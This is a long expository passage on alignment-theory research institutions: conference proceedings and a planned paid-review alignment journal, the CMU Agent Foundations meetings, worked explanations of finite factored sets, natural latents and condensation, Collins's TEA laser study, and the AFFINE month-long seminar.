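
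### What the second issue published

The organizers made submissions public on OpenReview, and a copy of the conference's website that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 links to them. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* (Riedel, MacKinlay et al., 2026) reproduces the reviewers' abstracts for three accepted papers, so the second issue had at least that many.

John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2025) wrote one of the three, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which studies very wide networks with random, untrained weights. It shows that such a network gives nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs when its activation function, the rule that each unit applies to its total input, meets two conditions. The function must be nonlinear, and its average output must be zero when its input follows a bell curve. ReLU,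 a popular activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, has an average output of about 0.4. Every input therefore produces some of the same activity, and a single layer's outputs for two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32. Subtracting 0.4 from each unit's output corrects this.

Once outputs behave as if they were random, researchers can calculate what should happen by chance. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, each on or off, and 10 outputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative. About one input pattern in 1,024 should make all ten outputs negative, or roughly 1,000 of the million or so possible patterns. If no pattern does, chance cannot plausibly explain it. Dunbar and Aaronson conjecture that when a network has this kind of rare property, there is always a short structural explanation for it. The Alignment Research Center,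 a theoretical research group, had proposed a similar conjecture for Boolean circuits. If the new one is true, it gives researchers trying to explain how networks work internally a definite target, because a complete explanation of a network should account for such properties.

The anonymous reviewer wrote a franker abstract than the paper's own, calling the theorem useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results".

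Abram Demski's paper, on when an agent using a decision theory has reason to keep it rather than rewrite it, got the longest reviewer's abstract of the three. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, who had led ILIAD's agent foundations track in 2024, signed it. He warns that the formalism is dense, that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers who want surprising mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He also explains why the paper might matter beyond its theorems. Decision theories are hard to compare because many of the tests assume an answer to the question in dispute. Demski tries to define what makes a test fair, and agreement on that might let researchers make progress.

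Aryeh Brill's paper models how a network of limited size might divide its capacity between circuits for single tasks and general circuits that use more capacity but help with every task. In the model, small networks use only single-task circuits, but above a certain size, a large share of capacity suddenly goes to general ones. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, points out that nothing in the model learns and that the paper does not explain why the general circuits appear so abruptly.

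All three abstracts would help a reader decide whether to spend an afternoon on the paper. But the editors picked them to advertise the idea, so the average abstract may be less helpful. The editors had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but report very little conflict.

The second issue was faster than the first but seems to have missed its target. According to Riedel and colleagues, the first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. The conference ended more than two months after the soft deadline, so at least some discussions ran past it. The editors could not tell whether reviewers had hurried for the money or because the conference was approaching. In April 2026, more than seven months after ODYSSEY, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. They expected to pay about $850 per paper, to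 cover one abstract and an average of two and a half reviews at $300 each. At that rate, 25 papers would cost $21,250.

There may not have been a third issue. The organizers promised a call for papers in *Announcing ILIAD2*, which announced ODYSSEY, but not in *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*. This is weak evidence, since a call could have followed separately. Stopping would make sense, however, because Riedel was by then starting a journal that would compete for the same papers and reviewers.

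### From proceedings to a journal

Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, and Riedel announced the project in early 2026. *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) named the ILIAD conferences as a precursor. MacKinlay and Riedel chose a journal over another conference because authors could publish at any time of year, because they wanted reviewers from neighboring fields who would never attend an alignment event, and because they thought deadlines made reviewers careless. ODYSSEY's experience gives some reason to worry about this choice, since the prompt reports came before a deadline and the slow replies came after it.

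The journal proposes to pay reviewers more and reward speed. Under one proposed schedule, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with a bonus of $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the abstract. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. Riedel and colleagues consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, given their estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They also list dangers, including favoritism by editors and the impression that researchers are pocketing charitable money. Government employees and some foreign students could not accept payment.

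Other journals have begun to pay reviewers too. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* describes one that pays $100 per review out of a £1,950 charge to authors. It has published 50 papers and registered more than 500 reviewers. Even modest payments may therefore help with recruitment, although not every registered reviewer will necessarily be good. Many independent alignment researchers could not afford such a charge. The alignment journal plans to charge authors nothing, so it depends on donors.

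The founders had hoped to take their first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. By October, according to *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel and Scope* (2026), the journal was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone that month. It had eight senior editors, including Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet. Its seven advisers included Paul Christiano; Geoffrey Irving, who had by then left the UK AI Security Institute; and Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist who works on safety at OpenAI. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, and Iliad was helping with operations.

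This is a much more serious undertaking than the Proceedings. Two managing editors, a head of operations and a software lead now do the work that the conference's organizers had done as an onerous side project. Their speed is still unproven. Riedel hoped to eventually cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, but did not expect to manage that at first.

### Which papers belong

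Readers mostly wanted to know what the editors would accept. Under the organizers' post about the Proceedings, Jonas Hallgren asked about papers combining game theory with the mathematics of how networks connect, papers looking for agency in large social systems, and a taxonomy of how different fields define an agent. Riedel welcomed all three. A paper's topic had to be worth studying, and it had to be one that no other venue could review substantially better. This ruled out almost all interpretability research, which existing journals review. For subjects on the edge of the editors' knowledge, Riedel preferred an imperfect review to none, since reviewers could admit their uncertainty in the abstract. The taxonomy did not need to be novel, as long as a few researchers would find it much more useful than what already existed.

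When the journal was announced, one commenter argued that the main problems of alignment are philosophical and lack basic concepts, and asked whether the journal would take very speculative work, including ideas not yet clear to their own author. Riedel replied that the journal could review only subjects for which it had a good editor, and that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new journal in a technical field. But Riedel saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and asked for a list of philosophy papers it ought to have published.

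The editors later adopted a compromise on scope. It includes moral philosophy, and conceptual arguments qualify if they are "precise enough to be wrong". A submission's main claim must also remain significant if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappears. The precision requirement is sensible, because a referee can do little with an argument whose author is still working out the claim. But it means that the journal will receive ideas in agent foundations only after their authors have passed the stage when they most need advice.

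Another reader objected to the name, arguing that much of the work in scope was really theoretical AI safety and that some of it concerned which systems would be harmless for reasons unrelated to their values. The project was meant to bring two communities together, but a third reader thought the announcement was written for LessWrong and that phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" might put off other academics. Riedel answered that this was mostly how the editors talked, and promised more conventional language.

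### What reviewers can teach that colleagues cannot

Theorists can criticize each other's work in person at a conference, but a written review lets strangers examine the reasons for the criticism. If Herrmann had told Demski over lunch that his theorems needed strong assumptions, perhaps five people would have heard. In print, a student in another country can check the objection against the proof and decide that Herrmann is wrong. The editors encouraged this by telling reviewers to describe a paper's deficiencies instead of calling it weak. Nate Soares had found it very difficult to explain the intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems, and a reviewer who has to write 150 to 500 words for strangers must at least try to explain their own.

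Review can also reduce the risk that a close group will agree on something false, because it brings in people with no stake in a friendship or a shared research program. This works only if the editors find reviewers from outside the group, and a small field has few people who are both independent and well informed.

Conversation is better than peer review for almost everything before a paper exists. The veteran at Blackpool dropped an idea about debate after working through it with others for a few days. A referee would have seen the idea months later, when its author had already written it up and had a reason to defend it. A colleague can also ask what a word means and get an answer in seconds. The journal hopes to let reviewers ask such questions before writing a full report, but it treats needing to ask them as a sign that the paper is badly presented. In agent foundations, the question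 may arise because nobody has found the right definition yet.

The journal intends to let authors and reviewers use AI freely. After reviewers submit their own reports, it may also give them a specialized automated one, which costs $30 to $50 a paper. As AI makes proofs easier to check, human reviewers may be able to spend more time on the journal's other two criteria, which are largely matters of research judgment: whether a paper gives insight and whether it is worth a researcher's time now.

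Reviewers write public abstracts only for accepted papers, and the discussion of every paper stays confidential unless a reviewer chooses to publish some of their own comments. Newcomers can therefore learn what was good enough, with caveats, but seldom why an editor rejected a paper. The journal's best remedy is its request for negative results, including attempts to formalize an idea that failed for a reason the author can state. Theorists have many such results, which until now they have mostly shared with friends.

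## The Agent Foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon and the work that followed

A smaller series of conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh focuses almost entirely on agent foundations, which ILIAD covers alongside several other subjects. The 2025 Carnegie Mellon meeting is easier to assess than most because Abram Demski, who gave a talk there, later described how one conversation affected his research.

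### Five days in Pittsburgh

*Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited applications for a meeting of 30 to 40 people from 3 to 7 March 2025, with activities including talks and breakout sessions. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) described a meeting planned for about 35 people from 2 to 6 March 2026 as the third conference in the series. The first probably took place in 2023, since someone who replied to the 2025 invitation wrote that "the 2023 conference was great". Neither invitation gives its location, so it may not have been held at Carnegie Mellon.

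Iliad took the applications for 2026, but the invitations don't name a host department or a donor. Admission in 2025 was free and included lunch and dinner, but the organizers, unlike ILIAD's the year before, could not help with travel or accommodation. An independent researcher from California or Europe had to pay for a flight and most of a week in a hotel. People are more likely to make the trip if they already know who will be there.

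The 2025 organizers listed 17 possible topics, nearly all of them about how agents reason, decide and represent the world. They also advised participants to "never give in to acausal blackmail", a joke for people who know some decision theory. For 2026, Udell and colleagues cut the list to six headings: decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction, and bounded optimality (the best an agent can do with limited computing power). Neither list includes computational mechanics or debate, and nobody had to lead a track on how the topics fit together.

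The small size probably matters as much as the narrower program. In a group of 35, a participant can talk to everyone in five days by meeting seven new people a day. At the first ILIAD, which had about 120 people and lasted a week, that would have taken 17 a day, and many conversations would have started with people explaining their fields. The organizers encouraged a local student who worried about having nothing to contribute in 2026, but they couldn't promise anyone a place.

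### A talk Demski had given before

In his November 2025 essay on the year's research, Demski wrote that over a decade in AI safety, he and the people he worked with tended to start with what felt like a common project but eventually disagree deeply about what was worth doing. He attributed this to the field's lack of agreed standards, which left each researcher to rely on a personal sense of progress. He felt this pattern of divergence begin to reverse in the spring of 2025.

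At Carnegie Mellon, Demski gave roughly the same talk he had been giving for a year, and afterwards he had an excited discussion with Scott Garrabrant. Looking back, he did not think it differed much from their earlier conversations, but it felt "more concrete, more actionable" and affected his research in a way the earlier ones had not. Over the following weeks, discussions with his usual colleagues changed too, and it seemed to him that they had reached common ground after exploring in different directions.

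It is hard to say how much credit the conference deserves, since the talk, the colleague and much of the conversation were already familiar to Demski. Perhaps he had simply become ready for the idea, and the conference gave him an afternoon to hear it. Still, he had not reacted the same way the year before, and he followed up quickly.

That summer he developed the idea into a paper for ODYSSEY, "Communication & Trust" (Demski 2026, *Understanding Trust project update*). His earlier model of self-modification had put actions that rewrite the agent in a separate class, whose effects the agent knew for certain. In the new model, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, because a robot can disrupt its computation by spilling coffee on its circuits as well as by editing its code.

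Demski was surprised by how many ideas the paper connected. In it, he used two of Garrabrant's frameworks that he had previously admired "from a slight distance", finite factored sets and Cartesian frames, along with some of Andrew Critch's ideas about boundaries. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each choice the agent could make, a column for each way the environment could be, and the resulting world in each cell. Garrabrant later explained significant differences between the paper and his own idea, which Demski had partly misunderstood. Demski remained interested in pursuing both versions.

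### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's framework is easiest to see with one toss each of three fair coins, S, A and B. One observer sees S and A, so the first observation is X1 = (S, A). The other sees S and B, so the second is X2 = (S, B).

The coins have eight possible outcomes. Garrabrant treats any question about the coins as a partition, a way of dividing the outcomes into groups. "How did S land?" divides the eight outcomes into two groups of four, and so do the corresponding questions about A and B. These three partitions form a factorization of the set, because choosing one group from each partition always leaves exactly one outcome.

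Each variable then has a history, the smallest collection of factors that determines it. The history of X1 is S and A, and the history of X2 is S and B. One variable counts as earlier than another if its history is contained in the other's, so S is earlier than both X1 and X2. The framework thus derives a kind of time order from the factors without assuming one in advance. Two variables whose histories share no factors, such as A and B, are independent however biased the coins are, provided the tosses don't affect each other.

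Histories also show when independence is only a coincidence. Let M be the question of whether S and A match. If both coins are fair, learning how S landed leaves the probability of a match at one half, so S and M are independent. But their histories overlap, and the independence disappears if A is biased to land heads 90 percent of the time. Learning that S is heads then makes the probability of a match 90 percent.

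Researchers usually study causality by choosing the variables first and then drawing arrows between them. Garrabrant's approach can treat M and S equally from the start. This appeals to people who study agents, because the world does not come already divided into an agent, its environment and the variables that matter to each.

### When two minds must share a concept

In his work on natural latents, John Wentworth looked for conditions under which one mind's latent variables can always be translated into another's. Latent variables are the hidden variables a mind uses to explain what it observes, and two minds can explain the same events with different ones. This matters a great deal when a person wants to give an AI system a goal stated in terms of human concepts, because the system may have nothing corresponding to those concepts.

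In their *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell use two conditions. A variable is a natural latent of several observations if it satisfies both:

- **Mediation.** Once the variable is known, the observations are independent of one another.
- **Redundancy.** Each observation is enough to recover the variable.

The shared coin S meets both conditions. Once S is known, only A remains unknown in X1 and only B in X2, and A and B are independent. Each observer can also determine S from their own observation. The pair (S, A) satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because the second observer never sees A. A constant satisfies redundancy trivially but fails mediation, because the two observations still share S and so are not independent.

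*Natural Latents* also gives a test for whether an exact natural latent exists. There must be a quantity that can be computed from any one of the observations, with the same result whichever is used, and the observations must be independent once its value is known. Here each observer computes it by reading the first coin in the pair.

Any other natural latent, T, must carry the same information as S, though perhaps under a different name. Redundancy means that each observer can work out T from their own observation alone. Mediation means that the two observations are independent once S is known, so the observers' two calculations of T must be independent as well. But the calculations always agree, and two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so T is fixed once S is known. The same argument with S and T exchanged shows that T also fixes S, so each variable determines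 the other.

Exact natural latents are rare outside examples like this. Suppose each observer gets only one reading of S, which is wrong 10 percent of the time. Neither can recover S for certain, and no exact natural latent exists. But if each gets five independent readings and takes a majority vote, each will be right about 99 percent of the time. S is then an approximate natural latent, as in most of the interesting cases.

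### Condensation and the cost of an answer

Sam Eisenstat's paper for ODYSSEY, "Condensation: A Theory of Concepts", starts with the problem of how to organize information so that answering each question requires as little reading as possible. Ordinary compression makes a file as short as possible, but a reader usually has to unpack the whole file to find out anything in it.

Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains this with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep their information in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it is relevant to. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk has to fetch every notebook labelled with any of them. The notebooks must contain enough to answer each question. Only the amount of text fetched counts against the clerk, who can think for as long as necessary without penalty.

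In the coin example, the questions are "What is X1?" and "What is X2?", and a bit is the information in one fair coin. The table compares three ways to store the coins against the theoretical minimum from Claude Shannon's information theory.

| Storage | Cost of X1 | Cost of X2 | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S in a shared notebook, A and B in private ones | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| X1 and X2 in separate notebooks | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
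| All three coins in one shared notebook | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Minimum | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

With separate notebooks, a clerk who needs both observations reads S twice. With a single notebook, a clerk who needs only X1 must also read B. Only the arrangement that sorts the coins into shared and private variables reaches the minimum for every question. Eisenstat calls any arrangement that reaches it for every question a perfect condensation.

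He scores arrangements in two ways. The simple score adds up the information in every notebook fetched. The conditioned score counts only what a notebook adds to the more widely shared ones the clerk already has open. Suppose the shared notebook contains S and the private ones contain complete copies of X1 and X2. The simple score for both questions is 5 bits, but the conditioned score is only 3, because a clerk who knows S learns just one new bit from each private notebook. Perfect condensation requires only the conditioned score to reach the minimum. The arrangement in the first row of the table reaches it on both scores.

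Any perfect condensation of the two observations must have the information in S in the shared notebook, possibly in a different form. Suppose the shared notebook contains T. To answer a question about X1, the clerk reads T and the first private notebook. At the minimum cost, these together contain exactly as much information as X1 and are enough to reconstruct it, so X1 determines both of them, including T. By the same reasoning, X2 also determines T. At the minimum cost for both questions, the two private notebooks share no information beyond T, so X1 and X2 are independent given T. T is therefore a natural latent and must carry the same information as S.

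With more observations, condensation can describe structure that a single natural latent misses. Suppose the first two observers also see a coin R, so that X1 = (S, R, A) and X2 = (S, R, B), while a third observer sees only S and a new coin, C. The three observations together have no natural latent. Every observer can recover S, but the first two observations also share R, which the third observer cannot recover. A perfect condensation puts S in a notebook for all three questions, R in a notebook for the first two, and A, B and C in private notebooks.

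This is why Demski regards condensation as an advance in Wentworth's program, although Eisenstat disagrees with Wentworth about what the mathematics means. Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, as if there were one correct way to represent the world, and is more interested in what different minds could have in common. But as Demski points out, Eisenstat's theorem gives conditions under which there is essentially one correct set of variables. If two arrangements come close to the minimum for every question, their contents must approximately correspond. People with quite different philosophies can therefore usefully work on the same theorem.

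### What condensation leaves out

Perfect condensation is often impossible. Suppose two observations are fair coin flips and a third records only whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. A notebook shared between two observations would have to be recoverable from each, and independent observations have no information in common. Each observation therefore needs a private notebook containing one bit. The clerk must read 3 bits to answer a visitor who asks about all three observations, though together they contain only 2. Demski mentions the general form of this difficulty and expects it to be one way condensation is less tidy than compression.

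Demski also had reservations about condensation as a model of thinking. It ignores the amount of computation required, and he found it somewhat artificial for a clerk to fetch every notebook with a matching label. Someone could instead treat "What are X1 and X2?" as a single complicated question and store a separate short answer to every possible question. Each answer would then take as little as possible to retrieve, but there would be no reason to share anything between answers. Demski suggested that a better theory might weigh the resources used for storage against those used for retrieval.

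In the comments, a reader asked why condensation gives any hope of interpreting AI systems, since different systems might not organize information in the same way. Demski replied that the theory gives some evidence that different minds would organize a problem similarly, because under certain conditions they provably would. The reader then asked how strong he considered that evidence, and complained that mathematical theories of alignment tend to be too general to make progress on, depend on questionable assumptions and leave out computational cost, which is important. Demski had already conceded the last point in his review. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on whether real systems come close to meeting the theorem's conditions.

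In *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), Jan Kirchner gives an example in which a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two in that topic. Storing the topic once and the choice of each word separately makes it possible to answer every question using the fewest bits. If the topic notebook is labelled with only the second and third words, a question about the first two takes 4 bits to answer instead of 3. A concept therefore has to be stored with the right label, and Kirchner argued that researchers who look for concepts inside neural networks usually pay too little attention to labels.

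Kirchner then used condensation's score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, including GPT-2. A sparse autoencoder finds many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Principal component analysis, an older statistical method, finds the directions in which the network's activity varies most. On artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no concepts, the autoencoder's score was 86 percent of the way from the score for storing everything separately to the best possible score. It also did better on the openings of children's stories, where its leading feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

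Principal component analysis, the older method, won on another task, where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. Kirchner allowed each method four yes-or-no features. The autoencoder used its four to detect four particular words, which supplies only about 0.6 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify one word in 50. Each of the four features from principal component analysis picked out roughly a fifth of the words, and four such features can supply up to about 2.9 bits. Kirchner had expected the autoencoder to win, so the result is some evidence that the score measures something other than the experimenter's preferences.

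However, the experiment did not test Eisenstat's main claim. Kirchner compared the scores of different methods but did not check whether two networks or two autoencoders that score well find the same concepts. Kirchner called this the biggest gap and suggested testing it directly by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing what they find.

Eisenstat has since worked on the theory's conditions. A perfect condensation unrealistically requires any one relevant observation to reveal a shared variable completely. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) defines an "almost perfect" version, in which revealing the variable takes a sufficiently large number of observations. His example is a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of two dice rolls, so no single observation reveals how a die is biased, but enough of them together do. If the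 hidden variables in two such condensations influence sufficiently different sets of observations, he expects the variables to match one to one. Otherwise, a few variables in one condensation should determine each variable in the other.

He wants less artificial examples and explains why they are hard to find. In a picture of a tree, one variable might describe the tree's overall shape and another the shape of a branch. The theory can separate them cleanly if the branch is tiny. But if the branch makes up a large part of the tree, an observer who never looks at it cannot recover the overall shape, and the separation becomes less clean. This seriously restricts the theory, because many ordinary objects have parts of every size.

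Eisenstat also asked how the new conditions relate to the original scores. A researcher on Iliad's fellowship partly answered this by finding that an arrangement that scores close to the minimum satisfies most of the new conditions, but that the converse requires a stronger assumption. Eisenstat commented on the draft. Someone new was now working on a question Eisenstat had published, so condensation had become a shared problem in the way that matters for replacing an institute.

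### Old colleagues and newer ties

The evidence that several research programs are converging comes mainly from Demski, who warned that others might not share his impression. He saw the convergence mostly within his usual circle, naming Garrabrant, Eisenstat and a researcher known as TJ. He excluded a fourth colleague, Sahil, whose work still seemed separate.

Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat had known each other for years through MIRI, and Demski and Garrabrant had both attended the first boundaries workshop in 2024. The 2025 conference took place about eight months after Garrabrant's team left the institute, and it gave the former colleagues a week together when they no longer shared an office. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists a paper on factored space models, which extend Garrabrant's finite factored sets to infinite ones. The paper appeared in December 2024, three months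 before the conference, and Garrabrant and Eisenstat are among its authors.

This may be typical of such a small field. Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on natural abstractions, the subject that includes condensation, so at almost any meeting on the subject some of the participants will have met before.

However, personal contact had not been enough for Demski to understand Eisenstat's idea. He wrote that Eisenstat's thinking about concepts had been murky to him for several years, including some when they were colleagues at MIRI, and that the ODYSSEY paper clarified some of it. Demski does not connect that paper to a conversation at Carnegie Mellon. The summer conference may have helped simply by giving Eisenstat a reason to write forty pages of mathematics that other people could read.

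Demski's reaction to the paper is the most specific evidence of convergence, because researchers are much less willing to rewrite their work in someone else's notation than to praise that person's work. Demski had followed Garrabrant in representing variables as partitions in his own paper. Eisenstat used the standard definition and described how variables map onto one another. Demski decided that Eisenstat's choice was better and hoped to restate his own theory of agents in those terms.

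In January 2026, Demski described "Communication & Trust" as an incremental improvement on the previous year's paper, a less enthusiastic assessment than he had given in November. He still hoped that researchers would soon be able to define agency and alignment mathematically, mostly because of condensation. That month he published *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026), which came out of conversations with Eisenstat, though the two had not yet produced a joint paper on the theory.

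Demski's page for the MATS mentoring program, *Abram Demski*, describes a different project. He proposes to model human scientific progress and AI progress as two reasoners that use logical induction, a method that came out of MIRI in 2016, and to ask when one should trust the other. The page mentions condensation and natural latents only as useful background for applicants. The planned merger of his theory of agents with Eisenstat's theory of concepts therefore does not seem to be his main line of work, though the page is undated and he could be pursuing both projects.

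His recent coauthors did not come from the conference either. Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport joined him as coauthors of "Understanding Trust", his paper for the first ILIAD, after he mentored them through the AISC program in spring 2025. He had drafted the paper the year before, and the group used the draft as reading before they helped finish it.

Condensation has attracted a wider group than Demski's usual circle. Eisenstat credits Kaarel Hänni and James Cook with some of the ideas behind his research program, and thanks Cook and Jeremy Gillen for comments. Gillen and Daniel Chiang worked out how to convert between natural latents and condensations during a research residency that Iliad helped run. Kirchner took up the subject after reading Eisenstat's paper and mentions no meeting. These ties are better evidence of growth than Demski's renewed interest in his former colleagues' work, but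 they formed around a paper, and a residency gives people enough time to work through a paper.

Demski's connection with Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal learning agents, is probably the best example of a newer tie formed at the Carnegie Mellon conferences. Several discussions at the 2025 conference brought their views closer together, and they were still in touch in November.

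## Month-long seminars and the teaching of research judgment

Demski and Wyeth each had a research program before they talked in Pittsburgh, but a newcomer still has to learn how to choose a problem. Experienced researchers are often bad at explaining how they do it. Nate Soares blamed the difficulty on mathematical intuition. In an essay on Geoffrey Irving's research taste, Africa instead guesses that Irving doesn't consider his own opinions special. On this account, a good choice looks obvious to the person making it, so they may not think to explain it, and explaining something obvious is harder than it seems.

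Some of the best-known evidence that scientists know more than they write down comes from research on laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the sociologist Harry Collins was looking for a master's thesis topic in 1970 when he wandered into the laboratories at the University of Essex. He wrote about a group there that was trying to copy the laser, then looked at how other laboratories had succeeded in copying it.

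### Seven laboratories and one laser

The TEA laser contains carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure, much higher than in earlier gas lasers, which makes it more powerful. The difficulty is passing an even electrical discharge through the gas, because at that pressure the current tends to arc. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in early 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of official secrecy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

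*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) describes interviews at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser in 1971, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Collins met nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was considerable. The successful groups had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it or exchanged staff with it. Their first attempt after a visit often failed, and they had to go back or call again. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and they failed.

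Better instructions would not have solved the problem, because the laboratories with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One researcher needed previous experience to see that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which one group found impossibly difficult. But a second British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

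Secrecy accounts for some of the failures. Collins judged that the early articles were meant to do little more than establish who had been first, and some researchers told him that these articles would have misled more than they helped. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one scientist claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group trying to follow it still began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. Collins did not yet know whether the group's laser would work.

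Collins thought his conclusion applied to every science, "however pure", but his argument for this was philosophical. Even to solve an equation, he argued, a student has to know when two x's stand for the same thing, and no list of rules covers every case. He had chosen to study experimenters because their skills are easier to see, and he admitted that the laser was probably an unusually good illustration. He did not know how to study theorists directly. In other researchers' surveys, theorists were not aware of learning much outside formal publications. Collins answered that people can fail to notice where they learned something important.

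The surveys are probably close to the truth about finished theory, since a logician can check a proof of Löb's theorem from the page. Working with half-formed definitions is more like building the laser. But the laser builders could eventually tell whether they had learned the skill by whether the laser worked, and they could learn from people who had already succeeded. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, so a mentor can pass on experience of proving theorems and dropping bad ideas, but not of solving it.

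Collins later argued that this kind of craft knowledge belongs more to a community than to any individual (Taber 2013, reviewing Collins's 2010 book). Collins also told Physics Today that science is more about "learning a language or culture" than about passing on separate pieces of information. If so, newcomers to alignment theory need to talk with many people over more than a few days.

### A month in a Czech château

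The AFFINE seminar brought thirty participants to Hostačov, a château near Prague, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Mateusz Bagiński, a theorist with a background in cognitive science, started it with several colleagues. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) put the cost of preparing and running the seminar at $179,520, which a private donor then covered. That is about $6,000 per participant, or a little under $200 a day, less than half of what ODYSSEY's grants provided per person per day.

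The organizers especially wanted people who had not yet studied alignment in depth, whom MIRI had stopped inviting to its research workshops in 2014. Each week had four days of planned talks and workshops and two days of unconference. AFFINE lists 19 mentors, including Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Linda Linsefors, who had organized the Blackpool unconference. Some stayed for the whole month, while others came for part of it or spoke remotely.

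Participants did much of the teaching themselves. An app collected reading material and let people mark topics they were willing to explain, and others could book sessions with them. AFFINE's reasons were that there are few really good mentors, that having just one doesn't encourage a newcomer to take the initiative, and that explaining an idea forces people to reorganize what they know. The organizers concluded that most of the expertise participants gained came from one another, and that the most valuable activity was standing around a whiteboard and thinking.

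Collins's middlemen are a reason for some doubt. A participant who has just read about Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it) can probably explain it well enough, but is less likely to know which open questions about it are worth a year of work.

Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research before, raised a related objection when AFFINE was raising money. Mayer's students would not seriously try to solve the hard problems. They escaped into studying linear algebra or reading other people's work, where the path was clear. Mayer thought the organizers had no model of the skills a researcher needs, such as noticing one's own confusion and continuing when there is no obvious next step, and so could not teach them. Bagiński answered that the organizers knew about these difficulties. They wanted participants to understand the problem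 first, including which approaches predictably fail, and would then put a lot of effort into the skills, though he did not expect most people to acquire them. Mayer still thought the project was worth doing, and became one of the mentors.

The organizers' draft plan put participants into stable groups of three to five from the second week. Linsefors thought this was a mistake. An organizer known as plex agreed, reasoning that fixed groups suit joint research projects, but that people learning existing ideas benefit from changing partners because each new partner is someone else to teach.

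### Why participants expected a test

AFFINE argues that status and funding favor work that outsiders can easily evaluate, and that most training programs require results within months. In a field without a paradigm, the only dependable way to produce results that quickly is to work within an existing framing of the problem, so a newcomer who might have found a better framing never gets the chance. Wentworth had described a similar selection for easy problems across the whole field, but on AFFINE's account, a single program's deadline can cause it.

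The organizers think progress in AI strengthens their case. Models are getting very good at well-specified problems with a clear way to check the answer, and Demski told them that a recent version of Claude had passed "some sort of tipping point" in its usefulness to him. The organizers expect that the limit on research from now on will be skill at finding the right question.

They therefore told participants that nobody would judge them on output or on how many concepts they learned. Participants did not believe it, and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. AFFINE attributed this to how the world normally works, but participants were also right to think they were being assessed. AFFINE had announced that, if it could raise the money, it would offer about ten of the most promising participants a year-long fellowship, and that it would choose them partly by how well they collaborated.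 Bagiński had also written that the people who picked up the key points best were the most likely to learn the research skills.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, had warned in a comment on AFFINE's proposal that having participants present their learning to one another could create a pressure to "publish or perish". He suggested making it clear to everyone that a talk could earn full credit by describing a basic question the speaker had kept thinking about and explaining why the obvious answers were unsatisfactory. He also wanted set times for thinking alone, such as two-hour walks.

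About halfway through the month, the organizers called a mandatory meeting and told participants to stop, because the participants were concentrating far too much on producing something to show. One participant wrote in a comment that they had never heard of other organizers doing this, and called the seminar the best AI safety event they had been to. According to AFFINE, it finally helped to say plainly that the goal was ambitious theoretical work, that nobody could get far with it in a month, and that participants only had to "look in the right type of direction".

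AFFINE believes that participants came to think more freely, but admits that it cannot measure this. It points to the number of whiteboards they filled and refilled instead of writing papers. This is weak evidence, since people trying to please their hosts can also fill whiteboards. The "right type of direction" is also a standard, though a less explicit one than a paper. Some assessment is probably unavoidable, because teaching research judgment sometimes requires telling a newcomer that an idea looks unpromising.

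A month without deadlines still seems reasonable. Over a longer period, the lack of output would become a problem, because writing an idea down is one of the main ways theorists find out that it doesn't work. AFFINE did not expect promising research results within the fellowship's year either.

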